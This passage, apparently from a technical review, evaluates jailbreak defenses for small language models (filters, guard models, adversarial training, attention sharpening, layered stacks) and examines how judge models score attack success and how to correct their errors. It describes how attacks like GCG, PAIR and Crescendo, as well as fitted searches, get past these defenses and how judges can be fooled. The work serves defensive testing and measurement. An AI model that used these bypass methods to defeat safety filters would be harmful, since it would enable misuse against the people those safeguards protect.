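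|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter: blocks prompts that contain improbable text | Near zero for GCG; almost no change for PAIR and PAP | 563 MB |
| Llama Guard 3-1B: classifies prompts as safe or unsafe | Roughly halved for most attacks; 2% lower for SimpleAdaptive | 2,886 MB |
| Retokenization: splits words into unusual pieces | About 20% on average for most attacks | 8 MB |
| Self-Reminder: adds a request to answer responsibly | At most 16% lower | None |
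| R2D2: trains the model against an attack | From 58% to 10% on average | None |

Wang and colleagues set the perplexity filter's threshold just high enough that none of their plain harmful questions would trigger it. This is a sensible way to avoid blocking ordinary sentences, but many of these models answer plain harmful questions without a jailbreak. On those models, the filter blocks prompts with gibberish suffixes but allows the plain questions that a novice would try first.

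Retokenization looks much better, partly because small models can fail to understand the request. Such failures also make low attack success rates on these models hard to interpret. When the defense broke up the words of one request, MobiLlama-1B read "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless, irrelevant answer. The model can presumably misread harmless questions too. The StableLM models, which coped better with the broken words or had less tendency to refuse, still gave harmful answers to 20% to 60% of requests.

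Self-Reminder, which reminds the model to be responsible, worked only on models that already had some tendency to refuse, because a reminder can't make up for safety training that the developer never did. In the more robust families, it cut the attack success rate to between 54% and 86% of its original value. In the less robust families it did little, and for MobileLLaMA the rate rose slightly.

Llama Guard 3-1B is a separate language model, so it needs its own memory, which is limited on small devices. Wang and colleagues ran four of their models on a phone with 16 GB of memory, of which about 6 GB was free for the model. The guard alone would take almost half of that free memory.

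The researchers do not say whether they reran the attacks with each defense switched on, and the value of the figures depends on this. Their detailed results show that at least two attacks, SimpleAdaptive and PAIR, must have produced new prompts when Llama Guard was filtering them. SimpleAdaptive's success rate rose on more than 20 of the 59 models, by as much as 13 percentage points, and PAIR's rose on three. Replaying old prompts could not have raised any rate, because a prompt filter can only block, and the models gave the same answer to the same prompt with random sampling off. For plain questions, human-written templates, AutoDAN, GCG and the other gradient methods, the rate rose on no model. Replayed prompts would give that result, but a fresh search might too.

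The prompts were new, but nothing in the description of the attacks indicates that the search fitted them to Llama Guard by using its verdicts as feedback, as the search did in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The halved rates for most attacks are therefore probably an optimistic estimate of how Llama Guard would do against someone trying to get past it.

### Adversarial training with R2D2

R2D2, a defense from *HarmBench*, attacks the model during training and teaches it to refuse the prompts that the attack finds, refreshing those prompts as the model changes. Nasr and colleagues point out that in research on image classifiers, only training that ran the attack inside the training loop, rather than using a fixed collection of attacks, gave meaningful robustness. Even then, the models were robust only to the kinds of attack used in the loop.

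Wang and colleagues used SimpleAdaptive as the attack in the loop. They picked three vulnerable models and tested them before and after training. Each cell below shows the attack success rate before training, then after.

| Attack | H2O-Danube3-500M | StableLM-2-1.6B | H2O-Danube3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 63% → 4% | 76% → 20% | 49% → 3% |
| SimpleAdaptive | 36% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 30% → 0% |
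| GCG | 63% → 20% | 69% → 11% | 74% → 36% |
| PAIR | 73% → 10% | 84% → 34% | 87% → 19% |
| PAP | 46% → 5% | 50% → 38% | 53% → 14% |
| Crescendo | 37% → 34% | 46% → 46% | 47% → 46% |

This is the largest improvement from any defense in the study, and it requires no extra computation when the model runs. Plain questions had been the easiest way to misuse these models, and most of them stopped working after training. Training made almost no difference against Crescendo, the only multi-turn attack in the study. With 70 questions per model, the differences in the last row are two fewer successes on the first model, no change on the second and one fewer on the third.

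Crescendo was also among the faster attacks to run. It needed about seven turns and a minute and a half per question, compared with about 20 minutes for GCG, although it relied on GPT-4o to write the messages. The 10% average over all twelve methods understates what an attacker could achieve by choosing the method, since Crescendo succeeded on 34% to 46% of the questions.

In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues reported in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that people who attacked over several turns succeeded on more than 70% of *HarmBench* requests, while automated single-turn attacks on the same defenses succeeded on less than 10%. Those tests are more than two years old, and language models such as the one in Crescendo can now do part of what the human testers did. The R2D2 results suggest that training small models on single-turn attacks still leaves the same gap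 between single-turn and multi-turn success rates.

Wang and colleagues don't report false-refusal rates for the three retrained models, so some of the improvement could come from models that refuse too much. No one designed an attack for R2D2. SimpleAdaptive's 0% success rate shows that the model learned to resist the attack it trained on. To learn more, a tester could start by giving a larger budget to PAIR, which still works on the 1.6-billion-parameter model about a third of the time.

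### Attention sharpening

Attention Sharpening, the defense by Hu, Chen and Ho, is a partial success that holds up better than most. When a model processes a prompt, it gives each token a weight that determines how much attention the token gets. The defense makes these weights more unequal. If $s_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, the sharpened weight is

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)},$$

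multiplied by a factor that keeps the total attention on the prompt unchanged. At $T = 1$ nothing changes. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. At $T = 0.2$, each weight is raised to the fifth power and rescaled, which gives 0.88 and 0.12.

Hu and colleagues expect sharpening the model's attention to help in two ways. If the harmful request already has the most attention, sharpening makes it stand out and the model refuses. If the surrounding jailbreak text has the most, the model may overlook the request and fail to answer it. The second is closer to confusion than to refusal, so it matters that ordinary answers got only slightly worse. In a standard comparison with an older model's answers, the average win rate across four models fell from 83% to 81%. SmoothLLM, which randomly alters the prompt, blocked more attacks but lowered the win rate to 66%.

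The four models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. All the prompts had worked without the defense, and on average 51% still worked with it, from 28% on Gemma2-9B to 75% on Mistral-7B.

The more demanding test ran a new GCG search on the defended models. The average success rate fell from 42% to 23% at $T = 0.2$ and was 34% at $T = 0.4$. The defense mostly helped the models that GCG could break easily. The rate fell from 63% to 11% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 11% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B, a difference of two requests in 100, which is too small to show whether the defense helped.

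RPO was tested in the same way, with GCG run against the active defense, and failed on 96% of requests. The models and search settings were different, but Attention Sharpening's drop from 63% to 11% is a real result and justifies a harder test, which hasn't been run yet. GCG optimized only for compliance, and a search fitted to the defense would also steer away from the attention pattern it exploits. Strengthening the defense by lowering $T$ also reduces win rates. The 81% comes from settings chosen separately for each model as a compromise, so it can't be paired with the 23%.

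### Layered defenses

If each defense stops some attacks, it is natural to combine several. Suppose one filter lets through 20% of jailbreaks and a second one also lets through 20%. If they fail independently, only 4% get past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, examined whether real defenses behave like this. For two defenses that see the same prompt and let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share that gets past both is

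$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures and $\sigma_k = \sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$ is the standard deviation of defense $k$'s failures, with each prompt counted as 1 if it gets through and 0 if not. With a correlation of 0.5, the two filters in the example would let through 12%, three times as much as independence predicts.

In one test, Vicuna-7B had seven defenses: a perplexity filter, a check for odd tokens, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, two classifiers that read the model's activations, a safety instruction, and a method that queries the model on scrambled copies of the prompt. The attacker knew each defense and searched for combinations of fluent framing sentences to get past them. When checking a defense took little compute, the search discarded every candidate that the defense would have blocked. When a defense changed the model's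 output, the search optimized the changed output.

Without a defense, the attack succeeded on 74% of 100 requests from *JailbreakBench*. The guard model cut this to 3%, and the scrambling method cut it to 65%. None of the other five defenses had an effect the test could detect, so the guard model provided most of the seven-defense stack's protection against this attack.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, with about a thirtieth of the search budget. The guard model, the only defense that had worked against the first attack, let through 19%, six times as much as before. A defender who had tested only the first attack would have greatly overestimated the guard.

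One of the activation classifiers uses an idea similar to the one behind small-model defenses such as GUARD-SLM. Given one harmful and one harmless ordinary prompt, it ranked the harmful one higher 93% of the time. But it blocked none of the attack prompts, because the search had moved their scores into the range of harmless ones. JBShield had also done well until an attacker could see its score. Good accuracy on prompts that nobody has optimized is a poor guide to how such a detector will perform under attack.

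The defenses tended to fail on the same requests, but that doesn't prove they share a technical weakness, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Two separate runs of the same attack on the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62 in which requests they broke, and no pair of defenses had a measurably higher correlation. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how hard each request was, the association between defenses, excluding pairs with the guard model, fell by 71%.

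For a developer, the result for the full stack matters more than the result for any pair of defenses. Wherever the data were good enough to compare, more attacks got through than the separate measurements had predicted. The stack also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, instead of the predicted 60%. A stack that refuses most harmless requests in a test would be hard to sell, even if it let few jailbreaks through. Each adjustable defense had been set to block only 1% of a collection of general instructions, but that rate didn't hold for other harmless prompts.

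Nasr and colleagues also found that their attacks got past several filters used together. They still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attempts, and nothing in the newer results contradicts that. Layering can help when one layer catches what another misses, but measuring the benefit requires attacking the whole stack, because results for each layer alone don't predict it.

### Models under 5 billion parameters

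None of the jailbreak defenses above is known to have faced a fitted attack while protecting a model with fewer than 5 billion parameters. The fitted tests with a stated model size used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the tests on smaller models used attacks not fitted to the defense. Applying results from one group of tests to the other requires some care, and works better for some defenses than for others.

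The findings about separate filters should apply best to small models. A filter checks the prompt before the model receives it, so it misses the same prompts whichever model it protects. PromptGuard made little difference to the success rate of adaptive attacks on any of four very different models. The attacker's prompt must also work on the small model, but many small models will answer a plainly worded harmful request. However, the evidence on PromptGuard comes from prompt injection, and a filter trained on harmful requests might have different weaknesses.

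Results for retrained models are harder to predict. R2D2 reduced PAP's success rate to 5% on a model with 500 million parameters but left it at 38% on one with 1.6 billion, so results differ a good deal even among small models. The 100% attack success rate against Circuit Breakers can't tell us what the same training would do to a 1-billion-parameter model. The defense could fail in the same way, or the training could damage so small a model that its answers stop making sense.

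In the study by Wang and colleagues, the multi-turn attack Crescendo tended to work better on the more capable small models. A developer who moves a defense to a newer, more capable model of the same size could therefore see multi-turn attacks succeed more often, even though the defense hasn't changed.

The only effective layer in the defense stack around Vicuna-7B was a guard model larger than Vicuna-7B itself. On a phone, a developer would have to replace that guard with a smaller one like Llama Guard 3-1B, which had almost no effect on the SimpleAdaptive attack even though nobody had fitted the attack to it.

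Prompt injection defenses on Qwen3-4B did well under static attacks and much worse under adaptive ones, which is some direct evidence that fitted attacks matter at this size. The equivalent jailbreak test is practical. At the speeds Wang and colleagues measured, one PAIR run over all 70 of their questions takes about six hours and one GCG run takes about 23. Feeding a defense's score into the search would add to that, but testing the three R2D2 models this way would still take only days on a single workstation.

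## Scoring the answers with a judge model

A fitted test of a small model can produce thousands of answers within days. People rarely read them all, so the attack success rate (ASR) is only as reliable as the judge model that scores them. A judge with a high error rate can make a broken defense look safe or a good one look useless, however well the tester designed the attack.

### Three kinds of judge

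The simplest judge checks an answer for refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. The results are easy to reproduce, but an answer can contain none of these phrases and still be harmless. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *TRAP*, had three people label a set of answers without seeing any judge's verdict. By majority vote, they labeled 45.8% of the answers harmful, while a refusal-phrase rule counted 79.2% as successful attacks.

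A trained classifier learns from answers that people have labeled. The best-known one comes from *HarmBench*. It has 13 billion parameters, more than any small model it scores, and checks whether an answer does what the request asked.

Guard models such as Llama Guard are also trained classifiers, but they are designed to block unsafe conversations, so they may flag an exchange because the request is harmful, regardless of the answer. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that measuring success by guard verdicts inflated the apparent success of encoding and code attacks by 41% to 68%, because the exchange repeated the harmful request. In the *TRAP* comparison, Llama Guard received only the answers and still flagged 73.3% of them, compared with 41.7% for the *HarmBench* classifier.

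The third option is an ordinary chat model with instructions to grade the answer. The simplest instruction asks for a yes or no. Others break the decision into parts. A scheme called StrongREJECT first asks whether the answer is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), then rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues give the published formula as

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8},$$

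and count a score above 0.5 as a success. A refusal scores zero. So does a rambling answer with the lowest rating on both scales, which a list of refusal phrases would have counted as a success.

Judges seem to be more accurate when they break the decision into parts. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled answers, using the same 27-billion-parameter chat model for every judge that needed one. JADES, which splits the request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best, agreeing with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. StrongREJECT came second and the *HarmBench* classifier also did well, while judges that rely mainly on a single overall verdict did worse. The designers of JADES had created one of the two sets, but JADES also came first on the other.

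### Precision, recall and false-positive rate

Three numbers describe a judge's errors, with human labels as the reference:

- Precision is the share of flagged answers that are really harmful.
- Recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that the judge flags.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be high despite serious errors when few answers are harmful. In one of Mu's sets, only 73 of 330 answers were harmful, so a judge that called everything harmless would have been 78% accurate. The judge from *JailbreakBench* was 85.5% accurate on that set, but its precision was only 64.7%, meaning that more than a third of the answers it counted as successful jailbreaks were harmless.

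*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured these errors for judges that run on modest hardware. It used 596 answers from the *HarmBench* validation set, each labeled by three people. By majority vote, about 270 answers were harmful and 326 harmless. The paper compared the *HarmBench* classifier with three small chat models given a short instruction to reply yes or no. The counts and false-positive rates in the table were calculated from the precision, recall and other figures that Gao reports.

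| Judge | Answers flagged | Harmful among those flagged | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HarmBench* classifier (13B) | 315 | 263 | 83.5% | 97.4% | 16% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 216 | 175 | 81.0% | 64.8% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 47 | 94.0% | 17.4% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 16 | 88.9% | 5.9% | 1% |

The classifier flagged too many answers as harmful, while the chat models missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful answers. If these answers had come from one attack, with one answer per request, the true attack success rate would have been 45%. Scoring with the classifier would have given 53%, and scoring with Qwen2.5-3B would have given 3%, which many papers would present as evidence of a nearly perfect defense.

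Phi-3.5-mini missed a third of the harmful answers and flagged about one in eight harmless ones. This is an exception to Gao's conclusion that the two kinds of judge fail in opposite ways.

These results don't show that chat models in general make poor judges. Gao did not tune the instruction, and the answers came from the set that the classifier's developers had used to validate it. Larger chat models have done much better. In the *TRAP* comparison, GPT-5.2 matched the human labels about as well as the *HarmBench* classifier did. *ATTCK-R* (2026) tested three chat models as judges on 279 labeled conversations. GPT-OSS-20B had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 86%, but Qwen-3-8B had only 62%. The evidence so far is against using a small model as the judge to save memory.

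### Correcting the reported rate

A tester who knows a judge's error rates can estimate the true ASR from the reported one. Let $a$ be the true ASR, $t$ the judge's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate. The judge flags a share $t$ of the harmful answers and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, so the reported ASR $m$ is on average

$$m = t\,a + f\,(1-a), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad a = \frac{m - f}{t - f}.$$

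The formula comes from 1978 work on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models. It applies when each request gets one answer. If the tester counts a request as broken when any of 100 answers is flagged, the judge's errors add up and the formula no longer holds.

Suppose the *HarmBench* classifier reports an ASR of 20% and makes errors at the rates in Gao's table. The corrected ASR is

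$$a = \frac{0.20 - 0.16}{0.974 - 0.16} \approx 5\%.$$

Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. That gives $0.20 \times 0.835$, or about 17%, more than three times as much.

The two methods disagree because precision depends on how many of the answers are harmful. In Gao's set, 45% were. If only 50 of 1,000 answers were harmful, the classifier would flag 49 of them, plus 152 (16%) of the 950 harmless ones. That makes 201 flagged answers, which matches the reported 20%, but only 49 are harmful. Precision therefore drops from 83.5% to 24%, although the classifier's ability to tell harmful answers from harmless ones has not changed. Multiplying 20% by 24% gives about 5%, in agreement with the formula.

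Gao's method therefore works for a judge with high recall if the tester measures precision on answers from the same test. Precision taken from another data set is most misleading when harmful answers are rare, as they are under a good defense.

For a judge that misses a lot, multiplying by precision moves the result in the wrong direction. Suppose Qwen2.5-7B reports an ASR of 3%. Gao's method lowers this to 2.8%. The formula, with a false-positive rate of 0.9%, gives

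$$a = \frac{0.03 - 0.009}{0.174 - 0.009} \approx 13\%.$$

Lee and colleagues also show that a judge's errors cancel out when the true ASR is $a = f/(f + 1 - t)$, because flagging harmless answers raises the measured ASR and missing harmful ones lowers it. With the error rates in Gao's table, the errors cancel at a true ASR of about 86% for the *HarmBench* classifier and 1% for Qwen2.5-7B. The classifier would therefore make almost any defense look worse than it is, and Qwen2.5-7B would make almost any look better.

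A corrected figure is also less certain than it looks, because the error rates are estimates. With 400 requests and Gao's 596 labels, the 95% interval from Lee and colleagues' method runs from 0 to about 12% in the classifier example and from under 1% to about 27% in the Qwen2.5-7B example. The formula divides by $t - f$, which is only 0.165 for Qwen2.5-7B, so any error in the numerator is multiplied by about six. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) advises treating all estimates with more caution when this difference is small, since changing the formula often won't fix them. Using a better judge is the practical solution.

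### Error rates depend on the answers

The worked examples borrowed their error rates from Gao's answers, but a real test should not do that, because a judge's error rates can vary with the answers it scores. The *HarmBench* classifier had a false-positive rate of 16% on Gao's answers. Wang and colleagues used the same classifier in their study of 59 small models, and it gave SimpleAdaptive an ASR of 0% on three models after R2D2 training. At a false-positive rate of 16%, it would have wrongly flagged about 11 of the 70 answers from each of those models. Most of those answers were probably plain refusals, which are easy to score, while Gao's set contained harder cases.

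The classifier's errors also vary with style. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful. The *HarmBench* classifier missed 12% of the harmful answers and flagged 22% of the harmless ones. Another model then rewrote the same answers as stories. A person labeling the new versions agreed with every original label, but the classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones. Many jailbreaks ask for a story, so this is a realistic source of error. Deliberate manipulation can cause more errors. Gao and *Know Thy Judge* both found that added text could make judges pass harmful answers as harmless, in some cases nearly every time.

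If a judge makes different errors on two systems, it can make them appear different when they are equally vulnerable. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. On the first system, the judge has a recall of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16%, so the measured ASR is 46%. On the second, the rates are 90% and 30%, so the measured ASR is 60%.

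The two systems could also be one model with and without a defense. A defense that adds warnings, shortens the answers or makes them less coherent may change how often the judge is wrong, so the tester needs the judge's error rate for both conditions. Mia and colleagues used a different judge for each condition, which made the comparison even harder.

Lee and colleagues prove that their correction still works when the share of harmful answers changes, provided the judge's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. Fiedler tested cases where those rates change, using exam questions instead of jailbreaks. On biology questions, the difference between one judge's recall and false-positive rate was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In one such comparison, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence.

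*ATTCK-R* estimates that its judge has a false-positive rate of 12% and misses 15% of violations, and that the resulting error in the ASR is about 2.5 percentage points. That margin can mislead, because with those rates the error would be that small only if the true ASR were between roughly 35% and 54%. A defended model with a true ASR of 2% would have a reported ASR of about 13%.

### Judges on difficult answers

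*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of human labels for this problem. Schwinn and colleagues ran five attacks on four open models, from Gemma-3-1B to Qwen3-32B, using 100 requests from *HarmBench*. They scored all the answers with a version of StrongREJECT trained as a classifier. People then labeled 6,642 of the answers it flagged, and Schwinn and colleagues compared these labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the *HarmBench* classifier.

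The judges were tested on a subset of 2,746 answers, chosen so that half were harmful for every pair of attack and model and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges were right 57% of the time on average, or 53% by another figure in the paper. The *HarmBench* classifier was right on only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of the equivalent answers from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Answers from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge.

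Neither changing the threshold for a harmful verdict nor combining the judges helped much. On several requests, nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict.

The paper describes 1,437 of the labeled answers as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but gives the shares as 78% and 22%, the reverse of what the counts imply. The counts are almost certainly right, because the paper also states that the number of answers fell steadily from the lowest harmfulness score to the highest. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 counted as harmful, and if those were the three rarest of five scores, they could make up at most 60% of the total. So only about one in five of the answers that the first judge flagged was really harmful, even though the standard counted partial compliance and instructions that would fail in practice as harmful.

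Near-chance accuracy on these answers is compatible with Gao's 90% for the same *HarmBench* classifier, because people labeled only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged. This removed the easy refusals, and StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless answer that remained. A judge with similar weaknesses would flag every answer and score 50% on a balanced set.

A judge's errors matter even if they are a small part of a test. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are obvious refusals, which the judge scores correctly. It flags the other 100 as harmful, but only 22 are. The judge is 92% accurate, yet it reports an attack success rate of 10% when the true rate is 2.2%.

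Nobody labeled the answers that StrongREJECT had passed, so the labels show how often it flagged harmless answers but not how many harmful ones it missed. Schwinn and colleagues corrected the ASRs by multiplying them by precision measured on the same kind of answers. This avoids the problem with borrowed precision, but it can only lower an ASR, so the corrected rates might still be too low if StrongREJECT missed many harmful answers.

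### Rankings that changed with the judge

A biased judge often shifts some results more than others, which does more harm than a uniform shift because it can change their order. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One attack translated the request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the answer back into English. It ranked first of the eight under refusal-phrase matching, with an average ASR of 96%, but last, at 2.7%, when a 30-billion-parameter chat model judged the answers using the StrongREJECT rubric.

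A reading of the 50 final answers from one model, Vicuna-7B, showed that 31 merely translated the request, without refusing or helping. A trained classifier also ranked the translation attack first, at 63%, so replacing the phrase list with a model doesn't guarantee a sensible result.

The same trained classifier scored the nested-fiction attack DeepInception at 0% on all three models, while the rubric scored it at 37%. Without human labels for those answers, we can't tell which judge was more accurate. The classifier may misjudge stories, as the *HarmBench* classifier did in the test by Eiras and colleagues.

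Rankings changed in other comparisons too. In *TRAP*, no attack ranked first under all nine judges. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of all the attacks and the lowest after correction. Even recent judges give widely different results for small models. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that the ASRs from two newly released judges differed by about 30% for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

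These examples are about ranking attacks, but the same thing can happen when ranking defenses. Suppose one defense makes the model refuse in standard phrases and another makes it change the subject, and both prevent harm equally well. A phrase list would put the attack success rate near 0% for the first and near 100% for the second.

### Judges that guide the attack or filter the answers

Many attacks use a judge during the search to choose between prompts or decide when to stop. If the same judge also scores the final result, the attack can exploit its errors. Best-of-N can do this even if no one intends it, because repeated tries give even a rare judge error many chances to occur. Schwinn and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 tries per request. GCG-REINFORCE, a variant of GCG, directly optimizes the judge's score, so it may find prompts whose answers the judge wrongly scores as harmful.

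Schwinn and colleagues found that longer optimization did not lead to more harmful answers, as human ratings stayed roughly level over the course of the attacks. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they had labeled only answers that the first judge flagged, so many of the early answers in their data were already harmful.

*TRAP* is also the name of an attack in that paper. The same judge guided the attack's search and scored the main results, in which the attack had the highest ASR on six of seven models. The judge also gives lower scores to prompts with reversed text, even if the answer is readable and harmful, and one of the rival attacks relies on reversed text. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh disclose all this and rescored some of the answers with other judges, which changed the order of the attacks.

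Scoring with a separate judge reduces the problem, but judges trained in similar ways can make the same mistakes. Checking every successful attack by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did, is more reliable.

The reported ASR is too low rather than too high when the judge is also part of the defense. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 50 of 100 requests, and a filter on its output blocks 40 of those answers. The true ASR is 10%. If the tester uses the filter model as the judge, with the same settings, it will again judge the remaining 10 answers harmless. The reported ASR will be 0%, no matter how many harmful answers the filter missed. A judge from the same family as the filter may miss some of the same answers. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by filtering with Llama Guard and scoring with the *HarmBench* classifier.

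### Garbled answers from small models

Small models often give repetitive and off-topic answers, which can also mislead a judge. A phrase list counts all of them as successes. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated plain harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, phrase matching gave an ASR of 100%, twice the figure from their rubric judge. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

Trained judges can make similar mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study whose judge flagged answers consisting only of markers for unknown text or the end of the output, so the researchers had to remove those answers before scoring. Attacks that append strings of odd characters may cause more of these errors, since they can confuse the model as well as get past its refusals.

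Some defenses, such as Circuit Breakers, can themselves turn answers into nonsense. Schwinn and colleagues expect this to make judging harder but did not test any defenses. If a judge marks some of the nonsense as harmful, a working defense will appear to fail.

A 1-billion-parameter model may agree to give instructions for something dangerous and write a fluent answer that gets the chemistry wrong. Schwinn and colleagues would count that as harmful because the model complied. StrongREJECT would give it a low score if the answer was vague or unconvincing, but not necessarily if it was confidently wrong. Both standards are reasonable. Usefulness matters more for judging the danger from today's model, but compliance matters more if a stronger model will later run behind the same defense. The relevance scores that Wang and colleagues used can separate off-topic answers from those that are harmful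 by either standard.

### Checks to run

People should label a sample of answers from the test itself, including some that the judge did not flag, because a sample of flagged answers alone would hide the jailbreaks that the judge missed. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) did this for larger models, using 600 human-labeled answers. It balanced flagged and unflagged answers for the two models that the attacks broke most often. Its three judge models together agreed with the human labels on 89% of answers, but they missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology, compared with 11% in cybersecurity.

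The 89% agreement rate may be slightly too high, because reviewers rechecked every answer on which the judges and the people disagreed, but none on which they agreed. With only two possible labels, any change the reviewers made could only increase agreement.

With both kinds of answer labeled, the tester can estimate the true ASR directly. If $m$ is the share of answers flagged, $P$ the share of flagged answers that people confirm as harmful and $h$ the share of unflagged answers that people find harmful, then

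$$a = m\,P + (1-m)\,h.$$

Suppose a judge flags 12 of 400 answers as harmful, for a reported ASR of 3%. Human reviewers confirm 9 of the 12 as harmful and find 2 harmful answers in a sample of 100 unflagged ones. The estimated ASR is then $0.03 \times 0.75 + 0.97 \times 0.02$, or about 4.2%, which is higher than the reported rate even though a quarter of the flagged answers were harmless.

Even if people had found no harmful answers among those 100, the true share of misses could still be as high as 3%. That would be about 12 more successful attacks, as many as the judge flagged. When the reported ASR is this low, it may be best to have people label every answer, which would take less than seven hours for 400 answers at a minute each.

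A careful tester would also do the following:

1. Write down what counts as harmful before scoring, with a rule for partial, wrong and garbled answers.
2. Choose a judge that compares the answer with the request, and that neither guided the attack nor forms part of the defense.
3. Use the same judge, instructions and threshold with the defense on and off. Check that the judge itself doesn't refuse. In the *TRAP* comparison, Claude Opus 5 declined part of the sample, and counting those refusals as harmless verdicts brought its share of flagged answers down to 5%.
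4. Hide the judge's verdict and the state of the defense from the people who label the answers, and have at least two people label some of the same ones, since human labels contain errors too.
5. Report precision, recall and the false-positive rate separately for each attack and for the model with and without the defense, and give the raw ASR next to the corrected one.
6. Score the answers again with a different kind of judge. If the order of the defenses changes, label more answers before ranking them.
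7. Read every success against the defended model. If the attack made many tries per request, collect several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first, because that one may be the judge's mistake.
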